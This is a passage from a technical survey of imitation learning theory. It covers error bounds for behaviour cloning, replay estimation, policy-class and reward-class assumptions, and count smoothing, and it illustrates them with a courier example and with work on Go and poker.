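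4. For each candidate policy, use the map to calculate the probability of the same events.
5. Choose the policy whose probabilities are closest to the observed frequencies, measured by the sum of absolute differences.

All candidates behave exactly like the demonstrator until they leave the states in the first half. They lose nothing before then, so the algorithm only has to match the runs that leave. By step t, the total probability of these runs is at most of order |S|t/N. Estimating how this probability divides among |S| states produces an error of order √(|S|/N) × √(|S|t/N), or |S|√t/N. Summing over all steps gives |S|H^(3/2)/N, which saves a factor of √H. The full bound is the smaller of this and H√(|S|/N), up to constants.

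The table shows these rates for 1,000 states and 50 steps, with all constants set to 1 and losses capped at the maximum of 50 points.

| Runs | Behaviour cloning, no map | MIMIC-MD, with map |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 15.8 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 250,000 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2,500,000 | 1.0 | 0.14 |

These numbers compare rates and don't predict actual losses. The proof for MIMIC-MD has larger constants than the one for behaviour cloning. With those constants, MIMIC-MD's |S|H^(3/2)/N bound is lower than behaviour cloning's only when the horizon exceeds 144 steps, so at 50 steps the map gives no proven advantage. The constants are probably loose, and MIMIC-MD may well do better in practice.

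Knowing how actions change the state doesn't always help. Rajaraman and colleagues also describe an environment in which a run never leaves its starting state. A learner that starts in an unrecorded state can't reach a recorded one and can lose reward at every step, which gives a lower bound of order |S|H/N.

That left a factor of √H between the upper and lower bounds. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that H^(3/2)/N is unavoidable with three or more states. With two states, MIMIC-MD achieves a rate of H log(H)/N. They also showed how to solve MIMIC-MD's matching step in polynomial time.

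A four-state example explains the extra √H. A run usually begins in a safe state and moves to a fork with probability 1/N per step. One branch leads to a state that gives a reward of one point at every remaining step, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward. The demonstrator's choice at the fork may depend on the step, and a substantial fraction of those choices don't appear in the N recorded runs. The learner doesn't know which branch gives the reward, so it has to match how often the demonstrator takes each one. Each unrecorded choice changes that frequency by about 1/N in an unknown direction. Over H steps these errors partly cancel, leaving a total error of about √H/N, which can affect the reward at each of H steps.

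The demonstrator in this example may choose the branch that gives no reward. If the learner can assume that the demonstrator maximises reward, the gap in the example falls to order H log(NH)/N. Without a map, the same assumption does not change the worst-case rate.

### Replaying demonstrations in a simulator

Few learners have a complete table of transition probabilities, but many have a simulator. A common way to use one is moment matching, which searches for a policy whose simulated visits to states and actions resemble those in the record. This can help in unrecorded states, because a policy that returns from them to recorded states will match the record better.

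Moment matching can also reproduce chance variation in the recorded data. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the demonstrator's first action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the run stays there. In 100 recorded runs, 55 might end in the bad state by chance. A learner can match this figure by sometimes taking a first action that the demonstrator never took, and it then reaches the bad state too often. Its gap is of order H/√N, whereas behaviour cloning would have no gap because it would copy the recorded action.

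Replay estimation reduces this noise by generating more data. The learner first clones the demonstrator from half of the record, then runs the clone in the simulator many times. While the clone stays in states where its actions are reliable, these runs show what the demonstrator would have done under different chance events. Once the clone leaves those states, the learner uses the other half of the record. It then combines the visit frequencies from both sources and trains a policy to match them. In the example, thousands of simulated runs would bring the split close to 50/50, and the learner would gain little by deviating from the recorded action.

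MIMIC-MD is a special case of replay estimation in which a state counts as reliable if it appears in the first half of the record. Replay estimation has the same worst-case rate for tables but also works with neural networks, for which the researchers train several clones and trust them where they agree. In simulated walking and hopping tasks with added noise, it outperformed ordinary moment matching. When the researchers perturbed the starting states instead, both methods outperformed behaviour cloning.

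### From worst cases to ordinary problems

An upper bound holds for every problem of a given size, including easy ones, while a lower bound shows only that at least one hard problem exists. A roboticist with 200 demonstrations therefore can't use either bound to predict how well a cloned policy will work.

One reason is that most mistakes are not permanent. Suppose a single wrong action never lowers the learner's score over the rest of the run by more than 2 points, given how it acts afterwards. Each error in the step-by-step replacement argument then loses at most 2 points instead of H. With 1,000 states, 50 steps and 50,000 runs, the bound for a deterministic demonstrator falls from 22 points to 0.9.

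The bound also needs fewer runs when the demonstrator visits only some of the states. If it visits 100 of the 1,000 states, the other 900 add nothing to the missing mass, and the bound becomes informative after about 2,200 runs instead of 22,000. A learner can estimate the missing mass by removing one run at a time from the record. If the demonstrator is deterministic, multiplying the average missing mass per step by H² gives a bound on the expected loss for that particular problem. For example, an average missing mass of 0.1 percent per step over 50 steps limits the expected loss to 2.5 points.

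The rate at which the worst-case loss falls isn't the rate of improvement on any single problem either, because the hardest problem changes with N. In the trap example for 50,000 runs, each rare state has a probability of 1/50,001. If the learner collects 500,000 runs on the same problem, it will have seen almost every rare state, and its expected loss falls from 6.4 points to less than 0.001. The worst-case loss falls only to about 0.7, because a different problem with even rarer states is now the hardest.

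Most importantly, the trap example makes generalisation impossible by drawing the demonstrator's action separately for each state and step, so the recorded actions carry no information about the missing ones. A real courier heading for the depot will probably make related choices at neighbouring junctions. The lower bound for tables doesn't apply to a learner that can use that relationship.

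## Theorems for learners that assume structure in the policy or the reward

A learner can use the relationship between neighbouring junctions only if it assumes that one exists. If all deterministic policies are equally plausible before any data arrive, the learner is in the same position as in the trap example, and with four actions any guess at an unrecorded junction has a three in four chance of being wrong. This is an instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version in which every algorithm has the same expected error rate outside its training data, (|A| − 1)/|A| for |A| actions.

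Treating all policies as equally plausible is a strong assumption, because almost none has any pattern. A policy that picks one of four actions at each of 1,000 junctions takes 2,000 bits to write out, and fewer than one in a thousand such policies can be described in fewer than 1,990 bits. A courier who heads for the depot and avoids hills follows one of these rare policies. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well a learner's built-in preferences match the problems it meets.

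Theorists have mainly applied such preferences to the set of policies the demonstrator might follow or to the set of rewards the demonstrator might pursue.

### A limited set of policies

Foster and colleagues analyse log-loss behaviour cloning from N recorded runs, assuming that Π is finite and contains the demonstrator's policy.

They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over whole runs. To calculate it, take the square root of each run's probability under each policy, square the difference between the two roots, and add up over all possible runs. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no runs in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between learner and demonstrator is at most

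2 log(|Π|/δ) / N.

This formula follows from a short calculation. Suppose a wrong policy is at squared distance d from the demonstrator's. Dividing a run's probability under the wrong policy by its probability under the demonstrator's, then taking the square root, gives a quantity with expected value 1 − d/2. Over N independent runs, the product of these quantities has expected value (1 − d/2)^N, which is at most e^(−Nd/2). By Markov's inequality, this also bounds the chance that the wrong policy fits the record at least as well as the demonstrator's. When d exceeds 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N, that chance is below δ/|Π| for each such policy, so the chance that any of them fits the record at least as well is below δ.

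Each run counts as a single observation here, so the horizon does not appear. The number of policies matters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles log|Π|.

To turn this distance into lost reward for a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues consider the probability that learner and demonstrator disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because until the first disagreement both would produce the same run. A run without disagreement costs nothing, and any other run costs at most M, the largest possible total reward. The probability of disagreement is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, so with probability at least 1 − δ the imitation gap is at most

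8M log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

If each step can earn one point, M equals H and the gap grows linearly with the horizon. Ross and Bagnell's older argument started from an error rate per step and gave quadratic growth. An error rate of ε per step allows disagreement in up to a fraction Hε of the runs, which adds the extra factor of H.

### The full table as a special case

A table with one row per state can represent any of |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so log|Π| = |S| log|A|. Using a separate table for each of the H steps multiplies log|Π| by H. The following figures assume 1,000 states, four actions, 50 steps worth one point each, and a 5 percent chance of failure.

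| Policy class | Logarithm of its size | Runs before the bound falls below 50 points | Runs for a gap of at most 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidate policies | 6.9 | 85 | 4,200 |
| One table for all steps | 1,386 | 11,100 | 556,000 |
| A separate table for each step | 69,315 | 555,000 | 27.7 million |

In the last row, the number of runs needed again grows quadratically with H, as in the theory of tables, because the logarithm of the class size is now proportional to H. The general theorem is also looser there than the analysis designed for tables, which required about 55,000 runs for a guarantee of the same kind.

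Using one table for all steps removes a factor of H, because a decision recorded at a junction early in a run also applies there later. It doesn't help with junctions that are missing from the record. The required number of runs still grows in proportion to the number of states, so sparse data remain a problem.

Reducing that number requires an assumption that links states. One such assumption is that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d known features, such as whether the turn leads towards the depot and how steep the street is. Foster and colleagues show that the gap then falls as Md/N, up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of states, because all junctions share the same weights. If the courier cares about something that none of the features captures, the model may assign high probability to the wrong turns at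 unrecorded junctions.

Some dependence on the horizon is unavoidable when every step carries reward. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner has a gap of order H/N, even if it can query the demonstrator.

### Tests with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction about the horizon in simulated environments. In Walker2d, a two-legged figure with 17 state variables and six joint controls has to walk to the right. BeamRider is an Atari game with nine actions, whose state is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The team varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled rewards so that the demonstrator's total averaged 1. With the total fixed, the older analysis allows the gap to grow tenfold over that range.

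In Walker2d the gap stayed roughly constant, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. The team suggests that it shrank because longer runs contain more data. A 500-step run has ten times as many decisions as a 50-step run.

In contrast, the gap grew with the horizon when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the correct order, and it grew slightly in a driving game with obstacles. The researchers attribute both results to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex, which the theory represents as a larger log|Π|. As a rough check, they multiplied the norms of the demonstrator network's weight matrices. This measure of complexity rose with the horizon in both tasks, and much more steeply for the brackets.

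These conditions were favourable because the learner's network had the same architecture as the demonstrator's, so the assumption that Π contains the demonstrator held by design. The theorem is also little help in estimating how many runs a network needs. The Walker2d policy has about 5,700 weights, and counting every setting of 32-bit weights as a separate policy makes log|Π| about 126,000. The bound would then be uninformative below a million runs, although the researchers got useful policies from hundreds.

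In one Walker2d training session with 500 runs of 500 steps, log loss on held-out demonstrations closely tracked reward. Squared error tracked it less well, and some policies with nearly equal errors earned quite different rewards. Cowling's robot arm failed almost completely despite a low prediction error, so the close relationship may not hold for physical tasks.

### Demonstrators who vary their actions

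The Hellinger bound also holds when the demonstrator acts at random, but its consequences for reward are weaker. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap is then at most of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/N) + M log(N) log(|Π|/δ)/N.

Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. It is the expected squared difference between the value of the state and the value of the chosen action, summed over the steps of a run. A 60/40 choice between two equally quick streets adds nothing to σ², but if one street is worth one point more than the other, the choice adds 0.24. For a deterministic demonstrator σ² is zero, which restores the 1/N rate up to a logarithmic factor.

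In the worst case σ² is of order H², and the number of runs needed for a given gap again grows quadratically with the horizon, even for a small policy class. If no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a constant, σ² is at most of order H and the number of runs grows linearly. The √(σ²/N) term is unavoidable even with three states, two actions and two candidate policies, because for every learner there is a demonstrator that leaves it with a gap of that order with probability at least 1/8.

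A predictor can use the Hellinger bound without reference to reward. The learner's and the demonstrator's probabilities for any event in a run differ by at most the Hellinger distance. So with 1,000 candidates and 5,000 runs, a predictor's estimate of how often the courier crosses a particular bridge is off by at most about six percentage points, with 95 percent probability. But the bound does not rule out an infinite log loss.

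### When the true policy lies outside the class

All these guarantees assume that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. Suppose instead that a courier stops at one junction in a thousand, and Π contains only two policies. One matches the courier except that it never stops. The other chooses among the four actions at random. A single recorded stop reduces the likelihood of the first policy to zero, so maximum likelihood selects the second.

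In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that log loss can lead a learner to choose a policy much worse than the best one available, even if every candidate gives every action some probability. In their example, the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is ε², but the chosen candidate's is of order Hε², capped at a constant. More data does not help, because the learner converges on the wrong candidate.

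They also prove an upper limit on this amplification. If the demonstrator never takes an action more than W times as often as any candidate policy predicts, the error grows by a factor of at most order H log(W)/δ. A guarantee with a small chance of failure, δ, therefore allows a much larger error. The learner can remove this dependence on δ by splitting the data, fitting a policy to each part, and comparing the results on further data.

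The ρ-estimator, an existing statistical method, avoids amplification. It compares candidates in pairs over whole runs, using a bounded score so that no single run can decide the outcome. It then picks the candidate whose worst result across these comparisons is best. Searching over pairs makes the method impractical for large classes of candidates.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits one step at a time can have an error larger than the best candidate's by a factor of order H, even if the method knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the example behind this theorem, however, the best candidate's error is only 2^(−H), or about 10^(−15) for 50 steps, so multiplying it by 50 would make no practical difference. The amplification they found for log loss does not depend on such tiny errors.

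The choice of distance also matters. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure error by the relative entropy between the distributions of whole runs, and find that the approximation factor no longer grows with the horizon. In the courier example, the policy that never stops has infinite error under this measure, so maximum likelihood is right to reject it. This measure suits a predictor judged by log loss, but a learner that has to ride the bicycle might do very well without ever stopping.

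Reversing the relative entropy favours the second use. The reversed measure penalises a learner for doing what the demonstrator would not do, but only lightly for leaving out some of the demonstrator's habits. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that a learner using only the demonstrator's runs can come within a bounded factor of the best candidate by this measure. Their method needs the probability that the demonstrator gave to each recorded action. These probabilities are available when a smaller neural network learns from a larger one, but not from a courier's log, which records actions without their probabilities.

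Recording errors can also put the observed behaviour outside the class. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* adapts log loss to estimate the uncorrupted policy when the demonstrator's actions are corrupted with known probability η. The bound contains the factor (1 − η)^(−H−2). With 5 percent noise, that factor is about 14 for H = 50 steps and 32,000 for H = 200.

### Dividing continuous actions into bins

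Counts and finite classes require discrete actions, whereas a steering angle or joint force varies continuously. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse learners that replace each action by one of a finite set of representatives. For a demonstrator who varies, they bound the gap by a quantity of order

H√(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + H²ε_q,

where ε_q is the average distance between an action and its representative. The second term does not shrink as the record grows. No learner in the setting they study can avoid an error of at least order Hε_q.

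The bound requires the effects of a small change in an action to die away over time, and the policy to act similarly in nearby states. Evenly spaced bins preserve a form of this smoothness for deterministic demonstrators whose actions do not change too sharply between states. A quantiser learned from data may not preserve it, because it can assign two almost identical actions to distant representatives, and a small deviation from the demonstrator's path can then produce a very different action. Cao and Xie construct a case in which such a quantiser has a tiny average error on demonstrations, yet the learner loses reward at a constant rate per step, even with unlimited data.

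Finer action bins add little to the size of the policy class. With six controls, going from 10 bins per control to 100 doubles log|A|, from 13.8 to 27.6. Binning the states is a much bigger problem for a table, because ten bins for each of Walker2d's 17 state variables would give 10^17 rows, almost all of them empty. Cao and Xie leave states continuous and rely on the policy class to link them.

### A limited set of rewards

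The alternative is to assume little about how the demonstrator chooses and more about which choices are good. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) study learners that see one correct answer to each question, though other answers may also be correct. They treat the whole answer to a question as a single action. The learner knows a finite set R of possible reward functions, one of which is true. In the simplest version, each function marks every answer as correct or incorrect, and the demonstrator always answers correctly.

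A natural policy class for maximum likelihood contains every policy whose answers are all correct under some reward function in R. On recorded questions, the policy that maximises the likelihood copies the observed frequencies of answers. On new questions, it may give any answer that is correct under some reward function in R consistent with the recorded answers.

Maximum likelihood can fail even with only two candidate reward functions. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1. Under the strict function only 0 is correct, and under the lenient one both are. The strict function is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0, which is consistent with both functions. A policy that answers 0 to every recorded question and 1 to every other question is always correct under the lenient function. It gives the recorded answers probability 1, as the demonstrator's policy does, so maximum likelihood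 may select it. If recorded questions make up 1 percent of future ones, this policy is correct 1 percent of the time under the true function.

A sensible tie-break would solve this example, because 0 is correct under both functions. The learner could also shrink the class by allowing only one policy per reward function, the one that chooses uniformly among the answers that function accepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even without ties.

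For example, suppose a single question has 20 possible answers. The true function accepts 11 of them, a rival accepts 10, and they share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. That answer has probability 1/10 under the rival's policy and 1/11 under the true function's policy, so maximum likelihood selects the rival, whose policy is correct only one time in ten. More demonstrations increase the rival's likelihood advantage. A count table would repeat the demonstrated answer and always be correct.

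### A learner that hedges between rewards

Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that never settles on one reward function. It gives every function in R a weight of 1 and goes through the demonstrations in order:

1. For the next question, choose the answer with the greatest total weight of functions that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer.
3. Set the weight of every function that rejects the demonstrator's answer to zero.
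4. Double the weight of every function that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes in total, or 19 for a million reward functions, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were correct.

The proof bounds the total weight. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so the functions that accept only the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrator's. Step 3 removes the first group and step 4 doubles the weight of the second, so the total cannot rise above its starting value of |R|. The true function always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so its weight never falls, and it doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After k mistakes its weight is 2^k, which cannot exceed |R|.

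In the example with two functions, answer 0 starts with a weight of 2 and answer 1 with a weight of 1. The learner answers 0 from the start and is always correct.

To answer new questions, the learner picks one of its N earlier stages at random and answers as it would have then. If the questions come independently from the same source, its error rate is at most (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/N with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 reward functions in R, 5,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.1 percent. The bound does not depend on the number of possible questions or answers, so it holds even if almost every new question does not appear in the demonstrations.

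A softer version of the update allows for demonstrators who make mistakes. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward by Δ on average, the learner's gap to the demonstrator is at most of order √(Δ log|R|/N) + log|R|/N.

### Choosing between the two assumptions

Joshi and colleagues show that, for a demonstrator who always acts optimally, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Any small policy class yields an equally small reward class, in which each policy has a reward function that accepts exactly the actions it might take. But a small reward class can allow many policies. With 100 questions and two correct answers to each, a single reward function allows 3^100 policies (about 5 × 10^47), even if each policy can only give one of the correct answers or choose uniformly between the two.

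This comparison depends heavily on optimality. A courier who takes each possible turn some of the time is optimal only if all the turns are equally good. For people who make mistakes, neither assumption implies the other.

A small policy class is most plausible when the learner knows how the demonstrator makes decisions, as when one neural network copies another of the same design. It is less plausible for mathematical solutions written by many students, because the class would have to cover all their choices of wording and method. A limited set of standards for a correct solution is more plausible, and the learner only needs to produce one solution that meets them.

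Assuming structure in the reward barely helps a learner predict what the demonstrator will do. Suppose the reward class R contains only one function, which accepts every answer. A learner then needs no data to match the demonstrator's reward. But if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data is enough to learn which answers the demonstrator prefers on the unseen ones. For example, a courier company could use such a learner to deliver parcels, but not to forecast which streets its couriers will take.

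The hedging learner also takes a lot of memory and computation to run. A direct implementation stores a weight for every reward function, and a reward model with only ten 32-bit parameters has about 10^96 settings. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for future work. Their results extend to sequences of decisions in deterministic environments, where the learner can treat a whole route as one action, but not to streets with random traffic.

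To predict actions, a learner can combine a class of reward functions with an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. A common assumption is soft optimality, under which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value, so equally good actions are equally likely. Each reward function then determines exactly one policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning gives the same result as maximum likelihood over these policies when data is unlimited. In deterministic environments, the two methods also agree on finite data.

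If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner's excess relative entropy over the best policy in the class falls as 1/N, even when the demonstrator is not soft-optimal. The learner needs access to the environment to calculate where each action leads.

In the example with two reward functions, soft optimality lets the learner tell them apart. If a correct answer is e times as likely as an incorrect one, answer 0 has a probability of 0.73 under the strict function and 0.5 under the lenient one. Twenty demonstrations of answer 0 are therefore about 2,000 times as likely under the strict function. In the example with 20 answers, however, maximum likelihood still selects the wrong reward function, because the demonstrator always gives the same answer when several are equally good.

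## Smoothing the counts and borrowing from similar states

The simplest way to remove the zeros from a count table is to pretend that the demonstrator took every action once more than the record shows. Statisticians call this add-one smoothing:

π̂(a | s) = (N(s,a) + 1) / (N(s) + |A|).

The formula is the average of all possible policies, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. Suppose that, before any data, every probability distribution p over the |A| actions in a state is equally plausible. After the data, the plausibility of p is proportional to the product of p(b)^N(s,b) over all actions b. The average of p(a) is therefore the integral of p(a) times this product, divided by the integral of the product alone. The integral of the product of p(b)^k_b over all distributions p equals the product of the factorials k_b!, divided by (Σ k_b + |A| − 1)!. The extra factor of p(a) raises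 one exponent from N(s,a) to N(s,a) + 1, which multiplies the product of factorials by N(s,a) + 1 and the factorial below it by N(s) + |A|. The average is therefore (N(s,a) + 1) / (N(s) + |A|).

For the courier, the probability of a left turn at B falls from 1 to 4/7, and each of the other actions gets 1/7. The log loss for a right turn there is now 1.95 instead of infinite. Smoothing within a state fixes the problem of zero counts, but it doesn't help with unseen states such as C, where every action still has probability 1/4, as with the uniform filler.

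Adding one to every count can also flatten the rows too much. With 400 possible actions, a row with one visit gives the recorded action a probability of 2/401, or half a percent. Adding a smaller number helps (adding 0.1 gives left a probability of 0.91 at B), but *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) found that even this adjustable version is among the poorer methods. The better ones all use information from other rows.

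### Mixing a state's counts with a group's

Suppose A, B and C are junctions of the same type, and at junctions of this type the courier goes left 50 percent of the time, right 30 percent, straight on 10 percent and stops 10 percent. Interpolation mixes this group policy with each junction's own frequencies. If a junction has n visits, we might give its own frequencies a weight of n/(n+2) and give the rest to the group policy. B has three visits, all left, so the weights are 3/5 and 2/5, and the estimated probability of left is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. C has no visits, so its estimate is the group policy.

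| Junction | Visits | Left, by counting | Left, add-one | Left, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | undefined | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A weight of n/(n+k) has the same effect as adding k imaginary visits to the junction, divided among the actions according to the group policy. Add-one smoothing is the special case in which k equals the number of actions and the group policy is uniform.

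The imaginary visits reduce noise but introduce bias wherever a junction differs from its group. Let p be the courier's true rate of left turns at a junction and g the group's rate, which we can treat as known. The expected squared error of the interpolated estimate is

(k²(g − p)² + n·p(1 − p)) / (n + k)².

The best k is p(1 − p)/(g − p)², regardless of the number of visits. If the true rate p is 60 percent and the group's rate g is 50 percent, the best k is 24, so two imaginary visits are far too few. If the true rate is 10 percent and the group's is still 50, the best k is about 0.6. With three visits and k = 2, interpolation lowers the typical error from 28 percentage points to 17 when the true rate is 60 percent, but raises it from 17 to 19 when the true rate is 10 percent.

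More visits to a junction gradually remove this bias, but a junction with no visits keeps all of it, however much data the learner collects elsewhere. If C leads onto a bridge and the courier always goes straight on at C, the group policy has a log loss of 2.30, which is worse than the uniform filler's 1.39.

### Back-off in language models

Language modellers worked on the same problem for decades, because most sequences of even three words are missing from any collection of text. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, so it is a count table with a short history as its key. Chen and Goodman give the example of a text that contains neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou". Add-one smoothing makes the two equally likely, although "the" is much more common than "thou". Interpolating with the frequencies of single words corrects this. For longer histories, each table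 is interpolated with the one whose key is one word shorter.

An estimate should give most of the weight to a history's own counts if the history occurs thousands of times, but not if it occurs only once. Modellers fit these weights on text held out from the counts. If they used the same text for both, the best weights would always ignore the shorter histories, because no estimates fit a text better than the frequencies counted from it. Fitting a separate weight for every history would take too much data, so histories with similar counts share one.

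Katz back-off uses the shorter history only for words that never followed the longer one. To give those words some probability, it reduces small counts, roughly by the Good–Turing rule. This rule treats an item that occurs r times as if it occurred (r + 1)·n_{r+1}/n_r times, where n_r is the number of items that occur exactly r times. If 1,000 pairs of words occur once and 300 occur twice, a single occurrence counts as 0.6. Katz suggested leaving counts above five unchanged.

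In Kneser–Ney smoothing, the shorter history's estimate for a word depends on how many different words precede it, not how often it occurs. "Francisco" may be common in a text, but if it only ever follows "San", it is a bad guess after an unfamiliar word. Similarly, if most of the courier's recorded stops happened at one level crossing, the pooled frequencies would make stopping look likely at every new junction. Counting the junctions where the courier has ever stopped would avoid this.

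Chen and Goodman tested smoothing methods on several collections of text, and their own variant of Kneser–Ney consistently predicted best. Interpolation did better than Katz back-off with little training text and worse with a lot. Better smoothing also lowered the word error rate of a speech recogniser by up to one percentage point.

Dropping the oldest word is a natural way to shorten a word history. The features of a road junction have no obvious order, so someone has to decide whether the most similar junctions are the others on the same street or the others with traffic lights.

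### Aggregation and distance

State aggregation gives a group of states a single shared row. This fills empty rows quickly, but it introduces a bias that no amount of data removes. If the courier always turns left at one junction and right at another, and visits them equally often, a shared row gives each turn probability 1/2 at both junctions. A learner using that row takes the wrong turn half the time.

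Kernel smoothing replaces fixed groups with a distance. Every recorded decision votes for its action, with a weight K that falls with the distance d between its state and the new one:

π̂(a | s) = Σ over decisions i with action a of K(d(s, s_i)) / Σ over all i of K(d(s, s_i)).

Suppose C is 100 metres from B and 200 metres from A, and the weight is e^(−d/100). The estimated probability of going left at C is then 0.63. Junction A supplies 92 percent of the total weight, although it is twice as far away, because it has many more visits. A nearest-neighbour rule would use only the closest decisions, those at B, and predict left with certainty. Researchers have used such rules to control robots and to estimate clinicians' choices of treatment.

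The choice of distance matters at least as much as the formula. In *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations*, Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan (2021) tested a nearest-neighbour imitator on a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger. The grid has 25 squares, but the passenger's location and destination bring the number of states to 500. In an unseen state, the imitator copied an action recorded at the nearest square. It performed very poorly even after tuning, probably because the right direction from a square also depends on the passenger's location and destination, which this distance leaves out.

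Their own method also ignores the passenger and the destination, but it uses the recorded trips to learn where each move leads from each square, which is the same for every passenger. In an unseen state, the learner plans a route back to a state in the record and then resumes copying. This works only if the ignored variables don't affect where the moves lead. A version that considers only the taxi's north–south position needs less data but finds fewer useful routes.

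After 150 demonstrations, a plain count-table imitator, which asked a human for help in every unseen state, still needed help in 60 percent of test trips. The best version of the recovery method, which chooses among several ways of grouping states, came close to the expert's reward after about 80 demonstrations and almost never needed help. In a continuous navigation task, the advantage disappeared with about 1,000 demonstrations that started from anywhere.

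### Predicting moves in Go

Go positions rarely repeat after the opening, so a table keyed by the whole board is nearly useless for most of a game. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006), in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, applied a form of back-off to professional games. They defined 14 nested regions around a possible move, from a few neighbouring points to the full board. A pattern is an exact arrangement of stones in one of these regions, plus a few features such as whether the move rescues stones from immediate capture. The program represents each legal move by the largest matching pattern in its collection.

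The patterns came from 181,000 games, or about 45 million moves. The team kept only patterns that an expert had played at least twice, which reduced the number from about 600 million to 12 million. They also merged patterns that are rotations, reflections or colour-swapped copies of each other. Merging them has little risk of bias, because the rules of Go treat such positions almost identically.

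Each pattern has an estimated value, and the model assumes that the expert plays the move whose value is highest after some random variation. On 4,400 other games, the program ranked the expert's actual move first 34 percent of the time and among its top ten 76 percent of the time. It did best in the first 30 moves, where it often matched the full board and, when it did, almost always predicted correctly. Later it could match only small patterns. Back-off still gave it an answer in every position, but its predictions got worse as it had to discard more of the board.

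Stern and colleagues also tried a simpler model, which scores each pattern by how often experts played it when it was available. It ranked the experts' moves about equally well, so the choice of model would make little difference to a program that just plays its top-ranked move. But the simpler model's log loss over 750 games was much higher, at 630,000 compared with 450,000. At 250 moves per game, that is about 3.4 per move compared with 2.4. The simpler model doesn't take into account that exactly one move is played per turn, so its probabilities don't add up to 1.

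The program was strong in standard openings and weak in tactical fights, and human opponents judged it a modest amateur. It also seemed to play better against better opponents, which the team attributes to its having learned from expert games. Strong opponents probably lead it into positions more like the recorded ones.

Matching exact patterns wastes data, because two patterns that differ by one stone share no counts. Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, instead rated the separate features of a move and treated each move as a team of features competing against the other legal moves. Features that are common in the record then help to rate combinations that have never occurred. With only 652 training games, this method predicted 34.9 percent of moves. The two programs used different features and test games, so their similar accuracy is weak evidence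 of which is better, but Coulom's needed less than half a percent as many training games as the other.

### Modelling an opponent in poker

A poker program can use a model of its opponent to exploit the opponent's mistakes, but if the model is wrong, the program may lose more than it would have by playing cautiously. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, studied this problem in a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold 'em with about 6 billion states. They estimated the opponent's policy by counting its actions in each situation the opponent could distinguish. In unseen situations, they assumed that the opponent would call (match the current bet). Other default actions had worked much worse.

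An earlier method used one number, p, to express confidence in the whole model. It computed the best strategy against an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. Raising p made the program win more against the model but eventually less against the real opponent, even with a million observed games. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p at all made the program win less and become easier to exploit.

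It also mattered whom the opponent had played in the recorded games. A million games against a copy of itself were useless for this method, because the opponent never entered large parts of the game. A program that plays differently can reach those parts, where it has to rely on the default. Games against a simple program that never folds gave much better data, because they took the opponent into many more situations.

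They solved this by setting the confidence separately for each situation. One version gives the model a weight of n/(n+k) after n observations, the same rule as in the courier example, but gives the remaining weight to whichever behaviour would hurt the program most instead of to a group policy. With k = 1, as in their experiments, the model would have a weight of 3/4 in a situation with three observations and none in an unseen one. Johanson and Bowling proved that the resulting strategy is the best worst-case choice for someone who can't decide on a prior, as long as the prior is worth at most k imaginary observations in each situation.

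This version no longer overfitted, and neither did two others that increased the confidence placed in the model over ten observations. A fourth version still overfitted because it placed full confidence in the model after a single observation. It never used the default action, so noise in rows with little data must have been a serious problem by itself. A related version that increased confidence linearly gained very little from 100 or 1,000 observed games, but it also risked little. It could even make some use of the games in which the opponent played itself.

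Assuming the worst makes sense when an opponent wants the program to lose, but it would make little sense for predicting a courier's next turn.

### Keeping untried actions available

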